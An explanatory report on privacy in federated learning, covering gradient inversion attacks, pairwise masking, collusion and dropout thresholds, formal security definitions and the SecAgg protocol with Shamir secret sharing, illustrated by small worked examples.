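# Privacy in federated learning against a curious server and up to T colluding users

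## Federated learning, and why the server should see only a sum

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data from many parties who do not want to hand it over. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its uses since then: next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models that hospitals train on their separate medical records, and fraud detection across several banks. A participant, called a client or a user in the literature, may therefore be a phone or a whole organisation.

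### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google ran on Android phones. A phone reports to the server that it is available when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server chooses some of the available phones, typically a few hundred in that system, and sends each of them the current shared model with instructions for training it. These phones are the round's cohort, and N is their number. Each phone trains the model on its stored data and uploads the result. The server averages the uploads, updates the shared model, and starts again with a new cohort.

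The average gives more weight to users with more data. If user i trained on n_i examples and ended with parameters w_i (the list of numbers that make up the model), the new shared model is

w = (n_1 w_1 + … + n_N w_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N).

This is federated averaging (FedAvg), in which users usually take several training steps before they upload. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each user uploads a single gradient computed on one batch of examples. The gradient has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. "Local model" can mean whatever a user sends in a round, whether trained parameters, the change in them, or a gradient.

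Phones drop out of a training round when their owners unplug them or walk out of Wi-Fi range. Bonawitz and colleagues found that on average between 6% and 10% of the chosen phones dropped out, so the server typically invited 130% of its target number. If too few reported in time, it abandoned the round. In a later, larger run for a Japanese keyboard model, described by Daly and colleagues, the server completed 3,000 rounds in 38 days with cohorts of 6,500, and 6.5 million phones received work at least once but never finished any.

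### What an upload gives away

Raw data never leaves the phone in federated learning, but the model updates sent to the server can still reveal private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) note in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that someone who inspects a user's latest update can in some circumstances pick out individual words that the user typed. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that model updates do not reflect private or personal information about users. This is wrong as a general statement, and odd in a survey that also covers gradient leakage.

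The server should see only a sum because a local model is a function of its training data, and an attacker can sometimes recover the data from the model. This is called gradient inversion, and in one common kind of network it takes little more than a division. Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies the input x by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result on only if it is positive. For a single training example that switches the neuron on, the gradient for the weights is c·x and the gradient for the bias is c, where c is the same number. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly.

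In a batch, the contributions of all the examples that switched the neuron on add together, so the division returns a useless blend unless only one example switched it on. The method in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) first recovers each example that was the only one to switch on some neuron. It then subtracts those examples' contributions from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single remaining example, and repeats the process until no such neuron is left.

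They tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons and fresh random weights. The server sent an unmodified model and read one FedSGD gradient from one user. From batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, the attack recovered exact copies of 99.7% of the images on average, with their labels. It recovered 94.7% from batches of 128 and only 17.5% from batches of 256. The results vary a good deal with the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same attack recovered 48.4% of a batch of 64 and almost nothing of a batch of 128. The attack also needs a fully connected first layer, and they leave FedAvg to future work.

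Gradients of language models can expose text in the same way. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed passages of 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from gradients of Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-4B-IT. On a measure of overlap with the true tokens, where 100 is a perfect match, the attack scored 98.8 for a single passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight.

There is also evidence that gradient inversion is difficult in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) tested attacks on modern image classifiers in their standard configurations, under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per gradient and a known label. Of five ImageNet models, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities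 of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that reconstruction is also much harder under FedAvg, which most real systems use and in which users take local training steps before sending an update.

These findings are compatible. Valadi and colleagues searched for an image whose gradient matches the observed one. They covered only vision and did not test attacks that use the division above or prior knowledge of what the images look like. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break. Whether an upload leaks depends on the architecture, the batch size and the number of local steps, and a phone owner controls none of these. This uncertainty can also hold projects back. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that local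 model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project went no further.

### Hiding each model inside the sum

A remedy that does not depend on such details follows from the averaging formula. Its numerator and denominator are both sums over users, so the server needs only these two totals and never any single w_i. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server the sum of the local models and nothing else about them. For a keyboard model, the server might then learn that somebody in the cohort typed a certain word, but not who.

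In the basic scheme, each pair of users agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One of them adds the mask to their local model and the other subtracts it from theirs. For example, suppose three users' local models are the single numbers 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Users 1 and 2 share the mask 9, users 1 and 3 share 14, and users 2 and 3 share 6.

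| User | Local model | Masks | Upload (wrapped at 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 9 + 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | − 9 + 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | − 14 − 6 | 16 |

The server adds 9, 2 and 16 to get 27, which wraps to 10. That is the correct sum of 3, 5 and 2, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server cannot recover the individual values from the uploads. Suppose it guesses that the local models were 7, 1 and 2, which also add up to 10. Masks of 1, 1 and 2 would have produced the same uploads. Every triple with the right sum fits exactly 17 of the possible mask settings, so the uploads don't help the server choose among these triples. Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) state the general result that, with uniformly random pairwise masks, the uploads look random apart from their sum. A real model has many parameters, and users mask each one separately.

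Because sums wrap around after 16, adding a uniformly random mask from 0 to 16 makes the upload equally likely to be any number in that range, whatever the value. Without the wraparound, an upload of 32 would reveal that the value and the mask were both 16. The set of numbers has to be finite because there is no uniform distribution over all whole numbers or all fractions.

Masking alone works with any wraparound point. A protocol that must also recover from dropouts has to reconstruct missing secrets by solving equations, which requires division. If the wraparound point is a prime number, we can divide by anything except zero. For example, with a wraparound point of 17, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which wraps to 1. A finite set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in this way is called a finite field.

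Model parameters are fractions such as 0.1372 or −0.05, so users first convert them to whole numbers. They multiply each one by a fixed scale, say 1,000, round the result (to 137 and −50), and use the upper half of the range for negative values. The server undoes the scaling at the end, which leaves a small rounding error. The range must be large enough to hold the biggest possible total, or the sum wraps around and comes out wrong. Sixteen-bit values from 1,024 users can add up to a 26-bit number. These extra bits account for most of the overhead in the 2017 protocol, which sends 1.73 times as much data as an unprotected upload for that many users and about a million parameters. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) takes rounding to its extreme by having each device keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.

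The masks no longer fully cancel if a user drops out before uploading. If user 3 drops out, the server holds 9 and 2, which add up to 11, but the two remaining local models add up to 8. The extra 3 comes from masks that user 3's upload would have cancelled, and the server cannot remove it. Practical protocols therefore have users store backup pieces of their secrets with one another, a technique called secret sharing.

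Google's older keyboard system uploaded gradients under secure aggregation, but the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe uploads the training data itself, in encrypted form, to protected server hardware. The hardware decrypts the data only for programs on a public record. Users then rely on the hardware, whose current generation has known security limitations, instead of on one another.

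### Curious servers, colluding users and dropouts

How much protection a protocol gives depends on how the parties behave. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but keeps everything it sees and tries to infer what it can. A malicious server may break the rules, for example by sending out an altered model or lying about who has dropped out. With batches of 300 ImageNet images, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 11.9% of the images as a passive server and 98% when the server could tamper with the network's first layer.

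Users can be curious too. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker is a fellow user. Colluding parties pool what they know. In the example above, if user 3 tells the server its two masks, the server can subtract 14 from user 1's upload. This leaves 12, which is still covered by the mask that user 1 shares with user 2. If user 2 colludes as well, the server can remove that mask and recover user 1's value, 3. No choice of masks could prevent this, because anyone who knows the sum and two of the three values can work out the third.

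A dropout is a user who starts the round and disappears before the end, with no bad intent. Dropping out and colluding are separate problems, and a protocol has to state how much of each it can bear:

- N is the size of the cohort.
- T, the collusion threshold, is the largest number of colluding users for which the privacy guarantee holds.
- D, the dropout tolerance, is the largest number of users who may disappear while the server can still recover the sum of the remaining local models.
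- U is the smallest number of users who must stay to the end.

If up to D users may leave, the protocol must work with the N − D who remain, so U can be at most N − D. With a cohort of 100 and a dropout tolerance of 30, U can be at most 70. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) instead uses U for the number of users who drop out.

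If the server and up to T users pool everything they hold, what can they learn about another user's local model?

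## What the guarantee says about a server and up to T colluding users

The coalition can learn the sum of the local models of the honest survivors, meaning the users outside the coalition whose uploads arrived in time. It can also work out whatever follows from that sum, but it learns nothing more from the protocol. Researchers define "nothing more" formally in two ways, both starting from the coalition's view.

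Bonawitz and colleagues, whose 2017 protocol is usually called SecAgg, define a party's view as its input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. The view leaves out the messages the party sent, because anyone who has the rest can recompute them. A coalition's view is its members' combined views. In the earlier three-user example, the local models are 3, 5 and 2, and the uploads are 9, 2 and 16, wrapped at 17. If the server colludes with user 3, their joint view contains the three uploads, user 3's model, and the masks 14 and 6 that user 3 shares with users 1 and 2.

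### Zero mutual information

So, He and colleagues (2021), in *LightSecAgg*, write the guarantee as an equation:

I(x_1, …, x_N ; Y | Σ x_i, Z_C) = 0, for every set C of at most T users.

Here x_i is user i's local model and Y is everything the server holds. The sum Σ x_i is over the survivors only. C is the set of colluding users, and Z_C is everything they hold, including their own models. The vertical bar means "given".

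The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A ; B | G) = H(A | G) − H(A | B, G).

H(A | G) is the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows G, and H(A | B, G) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees B. If there are n equally likely possibilities for A, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. If the mutual information between A and B given G is zero, seeing B does not reduce the uncertainty about A.

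Suppose that user 3 colludes and that, before the round, every number from 0 to 16 was equally likely for each user. The sum is 10 and user 3's model is 2, so the models of users 1 and 2 add up to 8 modulo 17. Seventeen pairs fit, from (0, 8) to (16, 9), so the uncertainty is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The server and user 3 can also remove user 3's masks from the uploads, which leaves 12 for user 1 and 13 for user 2. Each of the 17 pairs fits these numbers with exactly one value of the mask that users 1 and 2 share. For example, (0, 8) needs a mask of 12, and the true pair (3, 5) needs 9. All masks were equally likely, so all 17 pairs remain equally likely. The uncertainty is still 4.09 bits, and the mutual information is zero. If user 1's phone leaked the mask 9, the uncertainty would fall to zero and the mutual information would be the full 4.09 bits.

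A zero here means that the rest of the coalition's view reveals nothing about user 1 beyond what the coalition already knows and what the sum reveals. The server may still know a good deal about user 1 from other sources, and the sum itself may reveal more. The equation also does not require that models look random. Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, assume uniformly random, independent models when they prove that no protocol could send less data, but they note that their own protocol does not need the assumption. This matters in practice because all users in a round start from the same shared model, so their results resemble one another.

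Papers write the equation differently. Zhao and Sun list the server's messages one by one. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* includes the colluders' random keys in the view, before the bar, while So and colleagues put them after it. The placement doesn't matter, because users draw the keys independently of their models, so the keys alone reveal nothing about the models.

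The guarantee is worst-case because the equation must hold for every set C of colluders, combined with every pattern of dropouts that the protocol tolerates. With T = 30 and a cohort of 100, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 colluders.

### A view that someone could fake

Bonawitz and colleagues use another test: could someone who never saw the protocol run have produced the coalition's view? They prove that an efficient program, called a simulator, can do so. The simulator receives the colluders' models, the sum z of the honest survivors' models, and lists of who was still present at each step. It never receives an individual honest model. Leaving out the lists, the theorem reads:

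REAL_C(x_1, …, x_N) ≈ SIM_C(x_C, z).

REAL_C is the coalition's view in an actual run, which is random because the masks are random. SIM_C is the simulator's output, and x_C denotes the colluders' models. The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell REAL_C from SIM_C with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. If this holds, anything the coalition could compute from its real view it could also compute from a simulated one, and therefore from the sum and its own models.

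The three-user example shows how a simulator can work. The simulator is given user 3's model and masks and the sum z = 8, but not the models of users 1 and 2 (3 and 5). It draws a random number r from 0 to 16 and uses r and 8 − r, modulo 17, as the uploads of users 1 and 2 with user 3's masks removed. In the real run these numbers were 12 and 13, which the simulator produces when r = 12. Because the mask between users 1 and 2 is uniformly random, each of the 17 possible pairs is equally likely in a real run, just as it is in the simulation. The proof by Bonawitz and colleagues ends with the same construction, in which the simulator gives the honest users random uploads that add up to z.

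The theorem covers any coalition of the server and fewer than t users, where t is the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret, so the collusion threshold is T = t − 1. If a round fails because fewer than t masked models reach the server, the simulator does not receive the sum z, so the coalition does not learn even the sum.

When the real and fake views have exactly the same distribution, passing the simulation test also implies zero mutual information, because the view then depends on the honest models only through their sum. The remaining difference between the definitions is the ≈ sign.

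### Unconditional and computational secrecy

Zero mutual information is an unconditional guarantee, so it holds even against a server with unlimited computing power, because the missing information is not in the view. The simulation theorem for a curious server in SecAgg is computational, meaning that it holds against attackers with realistic computing power if certain mathematical problems are hard.

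A fresh random mask is as long as the model. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of users in SecAgg agrees on a short random seed, and both expand it into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. The users agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each sends out a public key and keeps a private one. The public keys pass through the server and in principle determine the seeds, so a server with unlimited computing power could work out the seeds, remove the masks and read every model. No one knows how to do this with ordinary computers at the key sizes in use.

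Protocols with an unconditional proof usually still depend on encryption, because the proof covers the masks and their shares but not their delivery. In LightSecAgg, users send one another encoded pieces of their masks, and So and colleagues note in a footnote that the server receives only encrypted versions of these pieces. The equation leaves the encrypted pieces out of Y. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* similarly assumes private channels between users, and Zhao and Sun assume a trusted third party that hands out the random numbers in advance. Phones generally cannot connect directly to one another, so their private channel is encrypted traffic through the server. A server could record that traffic and decrypt it years later, for example with a large quantum computer, which would break Diffie–Hellman.

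### Messages that arrive late

The sum in the equation runs over the survivors, but in the proofs the view includes uploads from all N users, even those the server has declared dropouts. The server cannot tell a phone that has gone from one that is slow, so it waits for a set time and then continues without the missing users, whose uploads may still arrive.

Bonawitz and colleagues describe how the server can learn a slow user's local model even when everyone follows the protocol and no one colludes. Suppose that user 3 in the example is slow. The server again holds a total of 11 from users 1 and 2, and asks them for the masks that they share with user 3. They send 14 and 6. The server subtracts both from 11 and gets −9, which wraps to 8, the correct sum for users 1 and 2. Then user 3's upload of 16 arrives. User 3 had subtracted 14 and 6 from the model, so the server adds them back and gets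 36, which wraps to 2, user 3's local model. SecAgg prevents this with a second mask for each user, which the next section explains.

So et al. prove privacy for the worst case, in which every user declared dropped is only delayed. Zhao and Sun also assume the server sees all first-round uploads, along with the recovery messages of every surviving user. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* goes further and includes in the server's view every recovery message any user might generate, whether or not the server receives or uses it. A protocol must therefore recover the sum when messages are missing and still keep individual updates private even if every message arrives.

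An honest dropout's model is not in the sum, so the coalition must learn nothing about it from the protocol, even if the upload arrives late. The guarantee is weaker for honest survivors because their models are in the sum.

It also follows that a protocol that tolerates dropouts needs more than one round of messages, as Zhao and Sun show. Suppose each of the three users sends one message and the server can decode the sum for whichever users respond. If only users 1 and 2 respond, the server must be able to compute their sum, 8, from their two messages. If all three respond, the server still has those two messages, so it can compute 8 as well as the full sum of 10, and subtract to get user 3's model. The users therefore need to learn whose uploads count before they send the server what it needs to remove the masks.

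### The server alone, the users alone, and both together

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) traces the usual definition to research on sensor networks and smart meters. That definition treats three coalitions separately.

A server without colluders is the case T = 0. It sees all the masked uploads and the recovery messages, but the guarantee allows it to learn only the sum. In SecAgg that sum includes at least t models, because the server cannot complete the recovery with fewer.

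In SecAgg, users who collude without the server learn nothing about the other users' models, however many of them collude, even 999 in a cohort of 1,000. The only message that depends on a user's model is the masked upload, which goes to the server. Other users receive only public keys, encrypted shares and lists of names. The simulator for this case can therefore run the protocol with zeros in place of the honest users' models, and the resulting view has exactly the same distribution as a real one. This part of the guarantee is unconditional and does not depend on t. The same reasoning applies to LightSecAgg, where users exchange only pieces of masks, but not to every protocol. In *Turbo-Aggregate* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020), groups of users pass protected running totals of the models from one group to the next, so colluding users hold messages that depend on other people's models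 even without the server's help.

"Learn nothing" also covers only one run of the protocol, and federated learning continues after it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that the sensor-network definition assumes the participants never receive the result, whereas in federated learning the server sends the updated model back to them. From that model, colluding users can often work out the average, and with it roughly the sum that the server saw. If 999 of the 1,000 users collude, they can then subtract their own contributions and obtain the last user's model. SecAgg's guarantee against users alone is correct, but it gives little protection when the users also receive the result.

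The threshold T matters most when the server and some users collude, because the server has the masked models and the users have shares of the secrets used to make the masks. In SecAgg, t colluding users could rebuild every secret and expose every upload, but t − 1 have too few shares to rebuild any. Bonawitz and colleagues also show that the number of honest models in the sum is at least t minus the number of colluders. With 1,000 users, t = 667 and 333 colluders, the coalition sees a sum of at least 334 honest models.

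### Definitions that keep the server out of the coalition

Not every paper considers collusion with the server. LightSecAgg (So and colleagues), Turbo-Aggregate, *FastSecAgg* (Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020) and the paper by Zhao and Sun all allow the server to collude with any set of up to T users, so T has the same meaning in them as in this report.

Schemes in which all users share one decryption key are different. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design for a small group of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server picks one client at random to generate a key pair and send it to all the other clients. Each client encrypts its gradient with the public key and uploads it. The server adds the encrypted gradients and returns the result, which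 the clients decrypt with the private key.

An honest-but-curious server learns less here than in SecAgg, since it does not even see the sum. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because organisations may not want an outside server to obtain their model. The clients also cannot read one another's gradients, as they receive only the total. But the server holds every client's encrypted gradient, and every client holds the key to decrypt them. If one client gives the server the key, or the server gives one client the encrypted gradients, every client's gradient is exposed. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues state this limit explicitly.

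*FLASHE* (2021) presents another encryption scheme for organisations. It allows up to N − 2 clients to collude with one another but assumes that none of them colludes with the server. If T counts the users who collude with the server, this is T = 0, compared with the T = N/2 that So and colleagues aim for. *FLASHE* justifies the assumption on the grounds that a server operator has no incentive to collude and would risk its reputation. According to the paper, the Chinese bank WeBank uses this trust model in FATE, its platform for federated learning between companies.

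| Scheme | What the server alone learns | What colluding users alone learn from the protocol | How many users may collude with the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | the sum | nothing | up to t − 1 |
| LightSecAgg | the sum | nothing | up to T |
| One shared key, as in BatchCrypt | nothing | the sum | none |

There is a reasonable case for the weaker assumption. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues observe that hospitals in a joint project know one another and can sign agreements before training starts, so a legal penalty can replace some of the cryptography. This argument covers deliberate collusion, but not an intruder who steals the key from the least careful hospital and copies the server's incoming traffic. That intruder sees exactly what a server colluding with one client would see. *FLASHE* also notes that clients may eavesdrop on one another's uploads, so each connection to the server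 needs its own additional encryption.

Homomorphic encryption does not require this choice. *Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) gives the devices different keys and considers a server that colludes with fewer than N − 1 of the N devices. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove security against a server colluding with all clients but one. In their protocol, each client also encrypts under its own key, and the clients must cooperate to decrypt the sum. However, every client in the round has to take part in the decryption, which suits a handful of hospitals with reliable servers better than a few hundred phones.

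A paper's guarantee covers collusion between the server and users if a single statement covers their pooled view. So and colleagues' equation includes both Y (what the server holds) and Z_C (what the colluders hold), and the simulation theorem for SecAgg allows the coalition to include the server. Separate proofs that the server learns nothing and that the clients learn nothing about one another do not give this guarantee. BatchCrypt's design satisfies both properties but fails as soon as one client and the server combine what they have. If a paper allows T colluding parties and counts the server as one of them, the guarantee covers the server with only T − 1 users.

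### When only one honest user is left

The SecAgg example in So et al. has three users, with T = 1 and D = 1. Any two of the three shares of a secret are enough to rebuild it. User 1 drops out before uploading, and the server recovers the sum of the other two models, which is 5 + 2 = 7 in the running example.

Now suppose user 2 colludes with the server and reveals the 5. The server subtracts it from 7 and gets 2, which is user 3's local model.

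No one has broken the protocol, and the guarantee still holds. The mutual information is zero because the sum and user 2's model already determine user 3's model, so the rest of the view adds no information about it. In the simulation form, the sum z that the simulator receives is user 3's model. User 3 has no privacy, but user 1, who dropped out, has lost none.

A survivor needs at least one other honest user in the sum. At least N − D users survive, and in the worst case all T colluders are among them. This leaves N − D − T honest survivors, so the condition is

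N − D − T ≥ 2.

With three users and T = 1, this allows no dropouts. Tolerating one colluder and one dropout takes at least four users.

The condition is stricter than the one under which the protocols work. So and colleagues prove their guarantees for every T and D with T + D < N, which allows N − D − T to be 1. Their stated design goal, T = N/2 with D = N/2 − 1, makes it 1. With 100 users, that means 50 colluders and 49 dropouts, and in the worst case the 51 survivors are the 50 colluders and one honest user. Lowering D to 48 would satisfy the condition.

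How much this matters depends on the size of the cohort. If 49 of 100 users drop out at random, the chance that all of them are honest is negligible. But with five hospitals, T = 2 and D = 2, if two hospitals collude and two drop out at random, both dropouts are honest in 3 cases out of 10, and the one remaining honest hospital is then exposed.

With the minimum of two honest survivors, the coalition learns the sum of their two models, and the guarantee does not cover what that sum reveals about each one.

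Because of the same subtraction, the guarantee does not protect the last user's model when N − 1 users collude. At T = N − 1, the requirement T + D < N allows no dropouts, so the last user's model is always in the sum and the coalition can subtract everything else. Zhao and Sun therefore consider only thresholds up to N − 2, and *FLASHE* allows at most N − 2 colluding clients. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues allow N − 1. Their theorem is correct at that value, but a coalition that sees the result can compute the remaining client's update, up to any rounding error in the encryption.

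## How secret sharing creates the threshold: the SecAgg protocol

When user 3 dropped out of the three-user example, the server recovered the sum by asking users 1 and 2 for the masks they shared with user 3, which works only if both reply. If user 2 also goes offline before replying, the server has to start another recovery, during which more users may drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that there could be as many recovery attempts as users. SecAgg avoids this by having each user split the secrets that generate their masks into shares and give these to the other users in advance. Shares from any t users are then enough to recover the secrets of a user who drops out. Fewer than t users learn nothing from their shares, which is the source of the collusion threshold.

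### Splitting a secret into shares

The method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, and relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and arithmetic wraps around at 17. The owner of the secret picks a random slope from 0 to 16, say 3, which gives the line

q(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

User 1 receives q(1) = 8, user 2 receives q(2) = 11 and user 3 receives q(3) = 14. The secret is q(0), which nobody receives.

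Any two users can rebuild the secret. Users 1 and 2 see that the line rises by 3 per step, so one step back from 8 gives the secret, 5. Users 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 5 too.

One user alone learns nothing about the secret. User 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. The owner chose the slope uniformly at random, so all 17 secrets are still equally likely.

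To require t shares instead of two, the owner uses a curve with more random coefficients:

q(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x² + … + a_(t−1) x^(t−1) (mod p).

Here s is the secret, p is a prime number, and the owner draws each coefficient a_1, …, a_(t−1) at random from 0 to p − 1. User i's share is q(i). It takes t points to determine such a curve. Someone with t − 1 shares can pick any value for the secret and find exactly one curve that passes through that value and all t − 1 shares, so every secret remains equally likely. With t shares, the secret follows from a formula:

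s = Σ_i q(i) · Π_(j≠i) j / (j − i) (mod p),

where i and j run over the t users whose shares are available. For users 1 and 3 this gives 8 · 3/2 + 14 · (−1/2) = 12 − 7 = 5.

With Shamir's method, any t shares reveal the whole secret, but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. If a user instead cut a 256-bit key into pieces, each piece would reveal some of the bits, and losing one piece would make the key unusable. The prime p must be larger than both the secret and the number of users. SecAgg splits cryptographic keys, so it needs a prime far larger than 17. Bonawitz and colleagues assume 256-bit shares when they estimate its overhead.

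### The four exchanges of SecAgg

SecAgg runs once in every training round. In the version for an honest-but-curious server, the users and the server exchange messages four times:

1. Each user generates two pairs of Diffie–Hellman keys, one for masks and one for encryption, and sends both public keys to the server. Once at least t users have responded, the server sends all of them the list of public keys.
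2. Each user draws a random private seed, b_i. The user splits this seed and their private mask key into one share of each per user, with threshold t. The user then encrypts each other user's two shares, and the server passes them on.
3. Each user adds masks to their local model and uploads the result.
4. The server tells the users whose uploads arrived. For each user who uploaded, those still present send the server their share of the private seed. For each user who completed the sharing step but did not upload, they send their share of the mask key. The server needs answers from at least t users.

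Any two users i and j can compute the same seed, s_ij, by each combining their own private mask key with the other's public mask key. The pseudorandom generator (PRG) expands this seed into their mask.

Each user splits their mask key, a single short secret, into shares. Once the server has rebuilt a missing user's mask key, it can combine it with the other users' public keys to recompute all of that user's pairwise masks. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts with a protocol that splits the pairwise masks themselves, then refines it. In a cohort of 1,000, that first protocol would require each user to split 999 masks, each as long as the model.

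Users must encrypt their shares with a different key from their mask key because the server rebuilds the mask keys of users who drop out. If a user encrypted shares with their mask key, the server could use the rebuilt key to decrypt every share that user had sent through the server. It could then reconstruct the user's private seed from its shares and compute the user's private mask.

With 1,000 users, the server forwards 999,000 small encrypted packets in the sharing step. But by Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, keys and shares come to only about 230 kilobytes per user in a cohort of 1,024, regardless of model size. A masked model with about a million parameters takes 3.4 megabytes.

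### The masked upload and the server's correction

Let m_ij be the mask that user i adds on account of user j. It equals +PRG(s_ij) if i is the smaller number and −PRG(s_ij) if i is the larger, so m_ij and m_ji always cancel. User i's upload is

y_i = x_i + PRG(b_i) + Σ_(j≠i) m_ij (mod R).

Here x_i is the local model, PRG(b_i) is the user's private mask, and the sum runs over the other users who completed the sharing step. Model values wrap around at R, which can differ from the prime used for the shares. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes an implementation for hospital recordings of brain activity that sets R to 2³² and rounds each parameter to a whole number below 2²², so the total for 70 users cannot wrap around.

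Let A be the users whose uploads arrived and B those who completed the sharing step but did not upload in time. When the server adds the uploads from A, the masks between members of A cancel. Their private masks remain, along with the masks they shared with members of B. The server subtracts both:

Σ_(i in A) x_i = Σ_(i in A) y_i − Σ_(i in A) PRG(b_i) − Σ_(i in A, j in B) m_ij (mod R).

It computes the private masks from the rebuilt private seeds of A and the leftover pairwise masks from the rebuilt mask keys of B.

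How the protocol handles a dropout depends on when the user leaves. If users drop out before the sharing step, the others leave them out of their masks, so the server has nothing to correct. If they drop out between sharing and uploading, the server must rebuild their mask keys. If they drop out after uploading, their models still count in the sum, because the other users hold shares of their private seeds.

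An earlier protocol for smart meters, which Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia published in 2011, could not handle this last case. It also combined pairwise masks with a private mask for each user. In its recovery step, each remaining user sent the server the sum of their private mask and the masks they shared with the missing users. If anyone else disappeared during this step, the protocol could not continue. Bonawitz and colleagues note that simply repeating the step could leak the private masks, and that the step's messages were almost as large as the original uploads.

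### Why a late user needs a private mask

Without private masks, the server could read a slow user's model, because it would already have removed that user's pairwise masks when the upload finally arrived. Adding private masks of 4, 7 and 12 to the three-user example changes the uploads as follows:

| User | Local model | Pairwise masks | Private mask | Upload (wrapped at 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
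| 1 | 3 | + 9 + 14 | + 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | − 9 + 6 | + 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | − 14 − 6 | + 12 | 11 |

Suppose user 3's upload does not arrive in time. The server adds 13 and 9 to get 22, which wraps to 5. Users 1 and 2 each send the server their shares of user 1's private seed, user 2's private seed and user 3's mask key. The server uses these shares to rebuild the private masks 4 and 7 and the pairwise masks 14 and 6. It subtracts all four from 5 to get −26, which wraps to 8, the correct sum of 3 and 5.

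Then user 3's upload of 11 arrives. The server adds back 14 and 6 and gets 31, which wraps to 14. Previously it obtained 2, user 3's model. This time the result is the model plus a private mask that the server doesn't know, and each of the 17 possible models fits exactly one value of that mask.

This protection would fail if the server also received t shares of user 3's private seed, since it could then subtract 12 from 14. Honest users therefore never reveal both kinds of share for the same user. The same rule protects users whose uploads arrive on time. The server already has user 1's private mask, so if it also had user 1's mask key, it could remove every mask from user 1's upload and read the model.

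SecAgg needs both kinds of mask because the server removes the private masks of users in the sum and the pairwise masks of users left out of it. The remaining mask protects each user's model. If users had only private masks, the server would have to rebuild the private mask of every user in the sum, and could then read each of their models.

An honest-but-curious server asks all users for the same kind of share about a given user, so the rule is enough. A malicious server could tell some users that user 3 had dropped out and others that user 3 was present. SecAgg counters this with a consistency check and a stricter threshold.

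### What the server and t − 1 users can put together

Suppose that the server pools everything with t − 1 users. Their joint view contains:

- every upload, including late ones, and every public key;
- the colluders' own models, seeds and private keys, and therefore every mask they share with anyone;
- t − 1 shares of each honest user's private seed and t − 1 shares of each honest user's mask key, all from the sharing step;
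- the further shares that honest users send during unmasking;
- the encrypted shares that honest users send one another, which the coalition cannot decrypt.

The shares from unmasking complete one of the two secrets for each honest user, and the coalition remains one share short of the other:

| Honest user | Secret the coalition can rebuild | Secret it cannot rebuild | What still hides the model |
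|---|---|---|---|
| Upload arrived in time | private seed | mask key | pairwise masks with other honest users in the sum |
| Declared a dropout | mask key | private seed | private mask |

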